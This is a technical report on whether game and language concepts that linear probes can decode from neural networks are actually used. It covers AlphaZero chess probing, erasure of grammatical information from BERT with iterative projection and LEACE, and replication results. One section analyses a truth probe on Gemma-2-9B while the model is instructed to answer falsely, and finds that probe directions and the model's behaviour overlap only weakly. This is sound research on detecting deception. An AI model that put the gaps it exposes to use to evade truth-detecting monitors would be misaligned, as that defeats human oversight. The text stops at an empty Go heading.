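# How often game concepts that can be decoded from a neural network turn out to be unused

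## What it means for a concept to be decodable and to be used

Researchers use probing to find out what information a neural network holds. They run many inputs through a trained network, record the numbers it computes along the way, and train a small separate classifier to predict a property of the input from those numbers. For networks that play board games, the property is usually one that human players have a name for, and researchers call it a concept.

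A chess player has the bishop pair while both of their bishops are on the board, and most players count it as a small advantage. The bishop pair is decodable from a chess network if a classifier can read it from the network's internal numbers. The network uses it if changing those numbers to indicate no bishop pair would change how the network rates moves or positions. Decodability is easy to test, even for a hundred concepts at a time, but testing for use requires an experiment on the network itself. A concept that a classifier reads easily may have no effect on the network's ratings.

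### The network and the probe

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses the bishop pair as its simplest example in probing AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero's chess network takes in a stack of 8 × 8 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, now and in the seven preceding positions. Twenty layers then transform this input in sequence. The numbers a layer outputs for one position are called its activations, and each layer has 16,384 of them. Each layer adds its own result to the activations it received (negative totals become zero), so information can carry over from layer to layer by default. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, researchers call this running total the residual stream.

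The network's last layer feeds two output heads. The policy head gives a probability for every move, and the value head gives the expected result of the game. AlphaZero chooses its move with a tree search, which explores continuations and combines the network's outputs for the positions it reaches, rather than simply playing the most probable move. In training, it ran 800 simulations per move. So "the output" can mean the move probabilities, the value or the move chosen after search, and a concept might affect one of these and not the others.

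McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position: for the bishop pair, 1 if the side to move has it and 0 if not. A linear probe predicts that number from the activations h of one layer:

prediction = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight per activation, w · h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the network. The weights also define the direction in activation space along which the prediction rises fastest. Most tests for use change the activations along such a direction.

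With 16,384 weights, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training positions. McGrath and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and they scored each probe on positions not used to train it. For numerical concepts, they trained on 100,000 positions, kept 30,000 for the final test, and measured r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. For the overall evaluation of Stockfish 8, a conventional engine with a hand-written scoring function, r² passed 0.75 after ten layers of the trained network, which is high for a quantity that AlphaZero's training did not use.

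### What a good score has to beat

A linear probe could detect the bishop pair without any network, by adding up the squares on the input grid where the player's bishops stand and checking for a total of two. (Two bishops on the same colour require a pawn that promoted to a bishop, which hardly ever happens.) A high score at layer ten might therefore mean only that the network passed its input along. To check for this, McGrath and colleagues also trained every probe on the raw input. Simple piece counts were predictable from the input and from every layer, before and after training, whereas many other concepts were easier to predict from the internal activations.

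An untrained network is a second useful baseline. Even random weights spread the input over many more numbers, which gives a linear probe more features to use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, cites several studies in which random features carried a good deal of decodable information. A probe's score on a trained network means little until one subtracts its score on a random one.

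A flexible probe can also learn the task on its own, relying little on what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech, then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed tag drawn at random from 45. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate on real tags (97.2% and 97.3%), but the linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags and the other scored 92.8%, giving selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy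 than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4).

The idea of a random control carries over to chess only in part. Words recur, so a probe that has memorised a word's tag can predict it in new text. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions and drew a random number for each one, and no probe can predict these numbers for positions it has not seen. Their control guards against flaws in the procedure, but it shows less about how much a probe could memorise.

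A concept is decodable at a layer when a linear probe at that layer predicts it on new examples more accurately than the controls do. Decodability is a matter of degree, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no r² value between 0 and 1 marks the point where a concept becomes present.

### From reading to use

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probing as evidence that a network encodes a property and as a source of hypotheses. They say probing cannot show that the model uses the property, since a layer may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. They also say that a poor probe score does not prove that the information is missing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the same position. This is no longer a minority view, though Belinkov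 wrote in 2021 that early work had largely assumed that networks use the properties that probes detect.

In chess, researchers can rarely test whether a network uses a concept by changing that concept on the board and watching how the network responds, because they cannot change the concept alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned against its own king, where moving the queen so that the opponent can no longer capture it puts the king in check. Researchers therefore tend to change the network's activations instead. McGrath and colleagues warn that this may push the network into states that never occur in play, where the later layers compute nonsense.

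A concept is used when changing the network's encoding of it changes a stated output in the way the concept predicts. If AlphaZero uses the bishop pair as human players do, deleting it from the activations should lower the value of positions in which the side to move has it. The definition requires a choice of layer, output and intervention, and the answer can differ with each. The value head might depend on the bishop pair while the policy head does not. Later layers might use the encoding at layer five but not the copy still present at layer eighteen. A change in the move probabilities might disappear after the search. A concept is unused if it can be decoded at the stated layer but changing it there has no such effect on the stated output; the network may still use it at another layer or for another output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *A Survey on the Linear Representation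 Hypothesis* that the claim that networks store features as directions is well defined only for a given model, location, definition of the feature and dataset.

Four kinds of test recur. Erasure removes the linearly readable trace of the concept. In the simplest version, which later methods refine, one subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

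Activation patching replaces some activations, or only their component along the probe's direction, with those from another input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h, giving h′ = h + αv, where v may be the probe's weights or the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Withholding changes the training, while the other tests work on a finished network. The researcher trains a network for which the concept is missing from the data or cannot help, then compares it with the original. Belinkov describes a language version in which every training example had the same value of some property, yet probes could still learn to predict that property from the resulting network.

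| Test | A positive result means | A null result means |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The output depended on something that went with the trace, perhaps the concept | The output does not need this trace; another copy or pathway may do the work |
| Activation patching | The patched part carries information that is enough to shift the output | That part, at that place, is not enough |
| Steering | Movement along this direction influences the output | This direction had no effect at this layer and strength |
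| Withholding | The concept shaped what the network learned | The network learned the same without it, and any remaining decodability is incidental |

A large enough change to a network's activations in almost any direction will alter the output. Careful experimenters therefore repeat the change along a random or deliberately irrelevant direction as a control and compare the effects.

### A network with two numbers

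Suppose a network has just two activations, h = (material, pawns on dark squares), and its only output is 2 × material. A probe with weights w = (0, 1) reads the pawn count perfectly. For a position with h = (3, 4), the output is 6. It stays 6 if we add ten to the pawn count, replace it with the count from another position, or erase it so that h′ = (3, 0). The network therefore doesn't use the pawn count, even though the probe can decode it.

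Now suppose the two numbers correlate, as they would in practice, since pawns are material. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages, positions one unit higher in dark-square pawns are on average 0.6 units higher in material. A researcher looks for the direction for "more dark-square pawns than average" by taking the difference in means. The gap in the first activation is 0.6 times the gap in the second, so the direction is v = (0.6, 1). It points partly along material, even though the network keeps the pawn count in a separate activation.

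Every test along v is now misleading. Steering by one step raises the output by 1.2. Erasing v changes the output from 2 × material to roughly 1.47 × material − 0.88 × pawns, so the network now depends on pawns, which it previously ignored. A random control direction would not reveal the mistake in a large network, because a random direction among 16,384 activations typically has about 1/128 of its length along any given axis, while v has about half of its length along material. Comparing only positions with equal material does help, since the difference in means then lies along the second activation alone.

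How far a probe leans towards other features depends on the fitting method. Least squares on the exact pawn count would return (0, 1) here because the second activation is the count, but with some noise in that activation it would lean too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved a stronger result for classifiers that maximise the margin, meaning the gap between the two groups of examples. They assumed the best case, where the concept's own features separate the groups perfectly and using other features gains no accuracy. The classifier still uses the other features if they also separate the examples nearest the boundary, because this widens the gap. In their illustration, a network predicts a person's profession without using gender, but erasing the slanted gender direction makes the prediction depend on gender.

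Real networks seem to behave this way often enough to be a concern. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accurate concept classifiers often rely heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into separate features and found only a weak overlap between the features the probe weighted most and those the model's behaviour was sensitive to. The shared features did influence both the probe and the model's behaviour.

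The same example can just as easily produce the opposite error, a null result for a concept that the network does use. Suppose the material activation carries a little noise, and a third activation, which the output ignores, holds an exact copy of material at a thousandth of the size. A least-squares probe for material will read the exact copy, with a weight of 1,000. Steering along that probe changes the copy but not the output, so the researcher reports that the network does not use material. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) documents much the same pattern on synthetic sequences and in the language model Llama-2-7B. Plain least-squares probes fitted the data best, but activations varied orders of magnitude less along their directions than along the alternatives, and intervening along the least-squares directions barely changed the outputs. Ridge probes, which penalize large weights, found directions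 that did change the outputs once the penalty was tuned for that purpose.

Sometimes a steering test fails because the method is faulty. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a language model's written reasoning towards a different answer. As a check, the experimenters had decided in advance that the same intervention should change the answer when applied where the model states it. It did so in none of 400 cases, although it altered the next token in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere, and they declared the whole steering test uninterpretable. That seems right, because a null result is weak evidence unless the same intervention has worked somewhere.

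### Degrees of representing

People say that a network "represents" a concept when they mean anything from a good probe score to an intervention that changes the network's behaviour. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding makes the term more precise with three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must bear information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. A chess network would misrepresent the board if it registered a bishop pair where there was none and valued the position accordingly. Harding counts information as used if performance drops when one reduces the information that the later layers can read from the activations and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. This is hard to test because nobody knows in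 advance how the later layers read the information, so probes have to stand in for them. It is also hard to change only the target information, and an intervention along the slanted direction v fails to do so.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels that are easier to test experimentally, and tests them on a network that controls a robot arm. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new inputs of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe stays accurate when the experimenter changes the part of the input that the feature depends on. It is steerable if moving the activations along the probe's direction makes the network produce the actions it would have produced for the changed input.

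The researchers studied task progress, the fraction of the job still to do. A probe on an early layer predicted it with an r² of 0.95. But when they swapped the object named in the instruction, such as a pear for an apple, the probe's output hardly changed, so it had probably relied on the camera images alone. Training a new probe with swapped instructions fixed this, but its r² was only 0.33. Steering failed. When the researchers pushed the early layer forward by a fifth of the task, the outputs of probes on later layers didn't change, and the arm's actions didn't become more like those from later in the job. The probe was still good at detecting stuck robots, which shows that a signal can be useful for monitoring a network without affecting what the network does. The researchers call their negative result narrow because they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

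## Deleting grammatical information from language models

If a language model relies on information about which words are nouns, removing that information should make it worse at predicting words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing grammatical properties from a model's activations. Researchers still frame the question of use in terms of how removing information affects a model's predictions.

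The deletion experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in blanked-out words, and it has 768 activations for each word at each of its 12 layers. It is tiny and obsolete by 2026 standards, so the results are more useful for judging deletion as a test than for learning how current models handle grammar. Grammar was convenient to study because linguists had already labelled large collections of text, so the concepts had agreed names, as they do in chess.

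### Iterative nullspace projection

The deletion method came from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, who wanted to strip gender stereotypes from word representations. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations h. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per label (noun, verb and so on), and Wh gives a score for each label.
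2. Compute P = I − W⁺W. Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. W⁺W keeps the part of h that affects the classifier's scores, so P keeps everything else.
3. Replace every h with Ph. Since W(Ph) = 0, the classifier now gives every word the same scores. Mathematicians call the set of vectors that W sends to zero its null space, hence the method's name.
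4. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

For a yes-or-no property, W has a single row, so one round subtracts the probe's direction as described earlier. More rounds are needed because several directions usually carry part of the same information.

A network with two activations per word, h = (a, b), illustrates how much information the extra rounds can remove. Suppose nouns average (1, 1), verbs average (−1, −1), and both are equally common. Within each class, a and b vary independently, with variance 1 for a and 4 for b. The best linear classifier has weights w = (4, 1), giving more weight to a because it varies less. Projecting out that direction leaves only the component along (1, −4), where nouns average −0.73 and verbs +0.73, so a second classifier can still do better than chance.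 Projecting out the second direction leaves (0, 0) for every word.

The difference a − b averages zero for both nouns and verbs, so a linear classifier can't use it alone to tell them apart. If a later layer uses a − b to distinguish singular from plural, the deletion removes that information too. The output then gets worse, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network uses part of speech.

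### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues deleted each of six properties from BERT's last layer and counted how often BERT still ranked the correct word first. Two of the properties were part-of-speech labels, one coarse (12 labels) and one fine (45). The others were dependency labels (41), which give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object; named-entity labels (19), which mark people, places and the like; and two yes-or-no labels for whether a word starts or ends a phrase. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so accuracy was 94% before any deletion. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions.

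| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
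| Phrase start | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting information about coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting 264 random directions lowered it by about 4. A probe could decode where phrases start with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information did not lower word-prediction accuracy, which rose by 0.2 points.

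The kinds of mistakes BERT made after the deletion are better evidence than its fall in accuracy that it used part of speech in particular, because a model without that information should choose the wrong kind of word. When the researchers blanked out the word to be predicted, deleting coarse part of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners (words like "the") from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT now put "rotate" where "and" belonged and "final" where "a" belonged. Across 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, its guesses included 200 nouns and verbs before the deletion and 3,982 after.

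With the word blanked out, deleting phrase starts from BERT's last layer lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. The corresponding random deletions lowered it less, to 57.5% and 57.3%. Deletion had a larger effect in the middle layers, at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and layer 6 for phrase ends. BERT as a whole therefore does not ignore phrase boundaries, although they are close to unused at the last layer. It may well use them halfway through and then carry them forward.

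### Probe accuracy and importance

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no relation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). They concluded that a high probe score does not imply that the network later uses the information. This agreed with other work from 2020 showing that models encode properties irrelevant to their task.

The conclusion is right, but the correlation is poor support for it. With six properties, even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also a misleading measure of decodability. The named-entity probe had the highest accuracy, 93.5%, but most words are not names, and guessing "not a name" every time scores 86.1%. Subtracting the guessing baseline from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with damage to about 0.77. The six properties rank in exactly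 the same order by damage as by number of deleted directions. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that deletions of such unequal size make it hard to say which property matters more.

The phrase boundaries are stronger evidence, because one clear case of decodable information with no effect shows that a model may not use what a probe can decode. The comparison between layers is also stronger evidence. With the word visible, a probe could decode coarse part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but deleting that information did by far the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points more than the random control did.

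A concept can also stay decodable during training while a model's output moves away from it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two small open language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, through 143,000 training steps. The models' predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at steps 256 and 128, then moved away, while word frequency stayed just as easy to decode. The models may still have used word frequency, since a model can combine it with other information to make a better prediction.

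### How a deletion can mislead

Amnesic probing assumes that erasure removes only the target information, as Barez and colleagues note, but iterative projection can remove much more. To delete dependency labels, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. With the word visible, removing the same number of random dimensions reduced word accuracy from 94% to 12%, which left little for the targeted deletion to damage. With the word masked, accuracy fell to 4.7% after either deletion, so the test showed no difference between them.

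A second control in the same study measures this collateral damage. The researchers gave BERT the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. If the deletion had removed only the labels, accuracy should have recovered. For coarse part of speech it reached 97%, higher than before the deletion because the labels are additional information. For dependency labels it reached only 74%, so the deletion must have removed other useful information as well.

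Deleting one concept can also remove correlated information that a classifier uses. Kumar and colleagues tested iterative projection on classifiers they had trained to ignore a concept. One classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word, and it did not use sentence length. When the researchers deleted length, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, after enough rounds. It fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated in the data used for the deletion. Results on real text were similar. A classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts another fell to guessing when the researchers deleted the presence of negation words, except where negation and contradiction were uncorrelated. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used length and negation.

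Stopping the deletion early doesn't solve the problem. When length and number words matched in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the deletion began. The half-finished projection had mixed length into the features that the classifier did use.

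Deletion can also remove too little. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of deletion to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49%, but a small non-linear network still recovered gender 85% of the time. BERT's later layers are also non-linear, and Elazar and colleagues found that they could restore much of the deleted information. When the researchers deleted coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers may have used non-linear traces of the part of speech or recomputed it from other information about the word. So if an early deletion leaves the output unchanged, that is weak evidence that the network does not use the property.

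Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error in BERT. They used sentences with a blank for the verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", and BERT had to choose between "locks" and "lock". They intervened on whether the subject was singular or plural, then used separately trained probes to score, from 0 to 1, how completely the intervention had changed the subject's number and how well it had preserved the other noun's number. At the last layer, iterative projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preservation.

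Another method used the same classifiers to change the activations to encode the opposite value instead of deleting the information. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for preservation, and BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb form fell from 98.6% to almost zero. This is much clearer evidence than deletion gives that BERT uses the information, because the output changes to the specific answer that matches the new value.

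Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so after a deletion the scoring probes are applied to activations unlike any in their training data. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is deleting such a property at all, not a particular algorithm. No method they tested was reliable at every layer, but non-linear methods that replace the value instead of deleting it did best at layers 1 to 9.

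### LEACE

Much of the damage from iterative projection is avoidable. In the two-activation example, it removed both dimensions even though nouns and verbs differed on average only along (1, 1). Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. This method uses one projection to remove the direction that joins the class averages. In their tests on gender in word vectors, it blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection and disturbed the remaining information less.

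Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activations. They also found the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. The proof that equal averages are enough starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for nouns equals its score for the average of their activations. The standard training penalties are convex, so variation around that average can't lower the expected penalty. A linear classifier therefore can't do better on real nouns and verbs than on the two averages, and if those are equal, it can't beat a constant guess.

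Many edits make the averages coincide. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the one that changes the activations least:

r(h) = h − S⁺ Q S (h − μ)

The formula first subtracts the average activation vector, μ, from the activations. The whitening matrix S then rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction and no longer correlate with each other. Q keeps only the directions in which the rescaled activations vary together with the concept's labels, and S⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activations.

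In the noun and verb example, the formula subtracts 0.8a + 0.2b from both activations. The average noun (1, 1) and the average verb (−1, −1) both become (0, 0). The difference a − b doesn't change, so a later layer that uses it to detect plurals is unaffected. The average squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for mean projection and 7 for the two rounds of iterative projection.

LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier trained with a convex loss can do better than ignoring the activations, and that no other edit of the same mathematical form achieves this with a smaller average squared change. The guarantee applies to data distributed like the data used to fit the formula, and it does not cover non-linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless the way the data arose is known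 in detail. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes much the same dilemma three years later, in which linear erasure comes with proofs but is incomplete, while the non-linear methods that preceded the paper removed more but offered only limited guarantees.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT one layer at a time, with 18 labels. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and still left part of speech partly readable, whereas LEACE removed 17. Deletion with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11. Iterative projection had its greatest effect at layer 6, but in the original study it had peaked at layer 11. This inconsistency is another reason to distrust iterative projection.

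LEACE does so little damage that the researchers could apply it to the input of every layer in turn, which stops later layers from restoring the information in linear form. They did this in LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models from 2023 that are closer in design to current models than BERT is. They measured how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. For LLaMA-7B, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73 after they deleted part of speech, but stayed at 0.69 after they deleted random directions. For LLaMA-30B, deleting part of speech raised it from 0.62 to 1.96. These models therefore depend on linearly readable part-of-speech information or on something closely tied to it.

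It is less clear how much the models depend on grammatical information. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between activations raised LLaMA-7B's loss to 3.24 bits, nearly twice the LEACE figure, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to collateral damage. LEACE may cause some as well. Removing only part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than a predictor that uses only word frequencies, which would need 2.66 bits, but LEACE raised Pythia-12B's loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits.

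### The 2025 re-run

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. They could retest only the dependency and part-of-speech labels because the data for named entities and phrase boundaries were unavailable. The table gives word accuracy after each deletion, with the random control in brackets. Accuracy before deletion was 94.1% throughout.

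| Property | Iterative projection, 2020 | Iterative projection, 2025 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 7.1% (12.3%) | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 12.3% (56.5%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 61.9% (89.7%) | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Two of the three original findings did not replicate with the old method. For dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech, deleting random directions now did more harm than deleting the property, so the test gave no evidence that the model used either property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this to the random initialization of the classifiers, which affects how many rounds the method needs.

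The original conclusion holds for all three properties with mean projection and LEACE. Deleting the property lowered accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions hardly changed it. When the researchers gave the correct labels back, accuracy recovered to between 96% and 97% for every property after LEACE, but to only 87% for dependency labels after iterative projection.

The effects are much smaller under LEACE than in the 2020 results. The loss from deleting dependency labels shrinks from 87 points to 7, and the loss from deleting coarse part of speech shrinks from 32 points to 4. Dependency labels seemed to matter most in 2020, but under LEACE fine part of speech matters about three times as much. Function words are still affected most, at least determiners, conjunctions and pronouns, though the conjunction scores move in steps of 20 points and so are probably based on very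 few words.

Even the cleaner methods may delete more than grammatical information from function words. English has few determiners, and "the" is far more common than the rest, so the average activations for determiners must be close to the average for "the". Erasing the class average therefore also erases much of the information that identifies the word. The recovery test can't rule this out, because knowing that a word is a determiner is nearly enough to identify it. LEACE makes the deletion smaller, but it cannot separate a concept from information that always comes with it.

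No one has yet retested the null result for phrase boundaries with the newer methods, though it is the most important result for the question of unused concepts. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues expect that a retest would add little. They are probably right about phrase boundaries, because if a method that removes too much does no harm at the last layer, one that removes less should do no harm either. A retest could matter more for named entities. Elazar and colleagues counted them as used because deletion lowered accuracy to 83%, against 93% for the random control. That deletion removed 133 directions, and it is an open question how much of the loss would remain after a mean projection that deletes 19.

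### Splitting a truth probe into features

All these methods keep or delete a probe's direction as a whole. *Decodability is Not Causality*, from September 2026, split one into parts. The experiment used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model from 2024. The model was instructed to answer falsely, and replied "True" or "False" to true and false statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. At layer 20, a linear probe separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

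To divide the probe into parts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction with a strength, and only a few are active for any one input. The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and once by how much a small change in the feature's strength would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False".

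These two rankings had the weak overlap mentioned earlier. They shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. The top-200 overlap is far above the 2 or 3 features expected by chance, but nearly nine in ten of the probe's top 200 features are still missing from the model's top 200. The researchers then deleted sets of 16 features, counted how many answers flipped, and measured how far the probe's reading moved relative to its usual size. Every reply remained a valid "True" or "False".

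| Features deleted | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Editing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as editing the shared features did, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. The probe-aligned features also made up a larger part of the activations, so their weaker effect on the answers was not due to a smaller edit.

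The probe's output and the model's behaviour are more closely linked than this comparison suggests. The features with the largest effect on answers also had the largest effect on the probe. The researchers had selected these features by their actual contribution to the probe's output, which depends on how strongly a feature is active as well as on its direction. A feature can align perfectly with a probe and contribute almost nothing if it is rarely active, so it is a mistake to judge features by the probe's weights alone. Sensitivity alone was no better a guide, since features that ranked high only on that measure flipped about as few answers as the probe-aligned ones.

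The advantage of shared features also shrank on new data. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features that only the probe favoured. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one task.

Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model uses that direction by this report's definition, even though most of the features closest to it matter little.

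## AlphaZero-style networks in chess, Go and Hex

Researchers who studied game networks in 2021 and 2022 adopted probes from language research, but mostly did not adopt the practice of deleting a concept from the network's activations. Three of their studies, one each on chess, Go and Hex, remain the best-known catalogues of human concepts in AlphaZero-style networks, and together cover more than 150 concepts. The three studies measured how well a probe could read each concept, but did not edit the activations to see whether the network's moves changed. The clearest intervention on a human concept in these games comes from a later study of a single Go tactic.

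### Chess

McGrath and colleagues took some of their chess concepts from Stockfish 8's scoring function, using both its individual terms, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, and the total score. They added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and contested files. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps. The probes showed where in the network and when in training each concept became decodable.

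Probes could hardly read Stockfish's total score from the network at first. Their accuracy began to improve after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at 128,000. With each successive layer, probes became better at detecting whether the opponent threatens mate. Accuracy stayed near zero throughout for a few concepts. Many of the low-scoring concepts concerned pawns. The researchers suspect that the penalty on using many weights partly explains this, since there are more pawns than other pieces. A second training run gave similar results.

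A probe can score well without having found the concept it is labelled with. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the tenth-layer probe for Stockfish's total score made its worst errors. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play out the exchange, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it. The probe therefore seems to have read AlphaZero's own evaluation, at least in part. If steering along this probe's direction changed the value output, that might only show that AlphaZero uses its own evaluation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) later steered a chess network along Stockfish's terms and measured the effect on puzzle-solving.

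For threats and material imbalance, probe accuracy peaked at an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network probably uses these concepts in intermediate calculations and then discards them or stores them in a non-linear form. This explanation is plausible, but later layers could also have overwritten information that the network never used.

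The researchers came closest to the question of use when they predicted AlphaZero's value output from the concepts themselves:

predicted value = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c holds a position's scores on six Stockfish terms, each divided by its standard deviation, and tanh maps the result to the value head's range of −1 to 1. Material began to gain weight at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. Space had a fairly low weight. Imbalance, which scores combinations of pieces such as the bishop pair, had a small negative weight and made almost no difference to the prediction. When the researchers used only differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

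McGrath and colleagues describe a concept as "used" from the point where it gains weight in this regression. That is a weaker sense than this report's, because the regression takes c from the board and does not involve the activations. King safety would gain weight even if the network ignored it, provided the network responded to some correlated feature missing from the list. Imbalance is a candidate for an unused concept, because a probe can read it in the early layers but the value output barely varies with it once the other five terms are known. The network might still combine it with other information, or use it for the policy head, and only an intervention could show whether it does.

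Many concepts started to become decodable at around 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%. This timing hints that the new encodings led to the better moves, but training may have produced both independently. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation "and not causation in any forms". They also studied the network without its tree search, so their results do not show whether a concept affects the move AlphaZero finally plays.

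*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looks for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. It first finds directions along which the continuations AlphaZero's search preferred score higher than those it rejected. For each direction, it then selects positions that exemplify it, trains an earlier version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves in them, and checks whether the earlier version improves on other positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

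The 97.6% figure does not measure the share of concepts that AlphaZero leaves unused. The candidates had no human labels, and some applied only to a single position. The teaching uses a candidate's direction only to choose the lessons, so a student could learn from them even if no later layer of AlphaZero used that direction.

### Go

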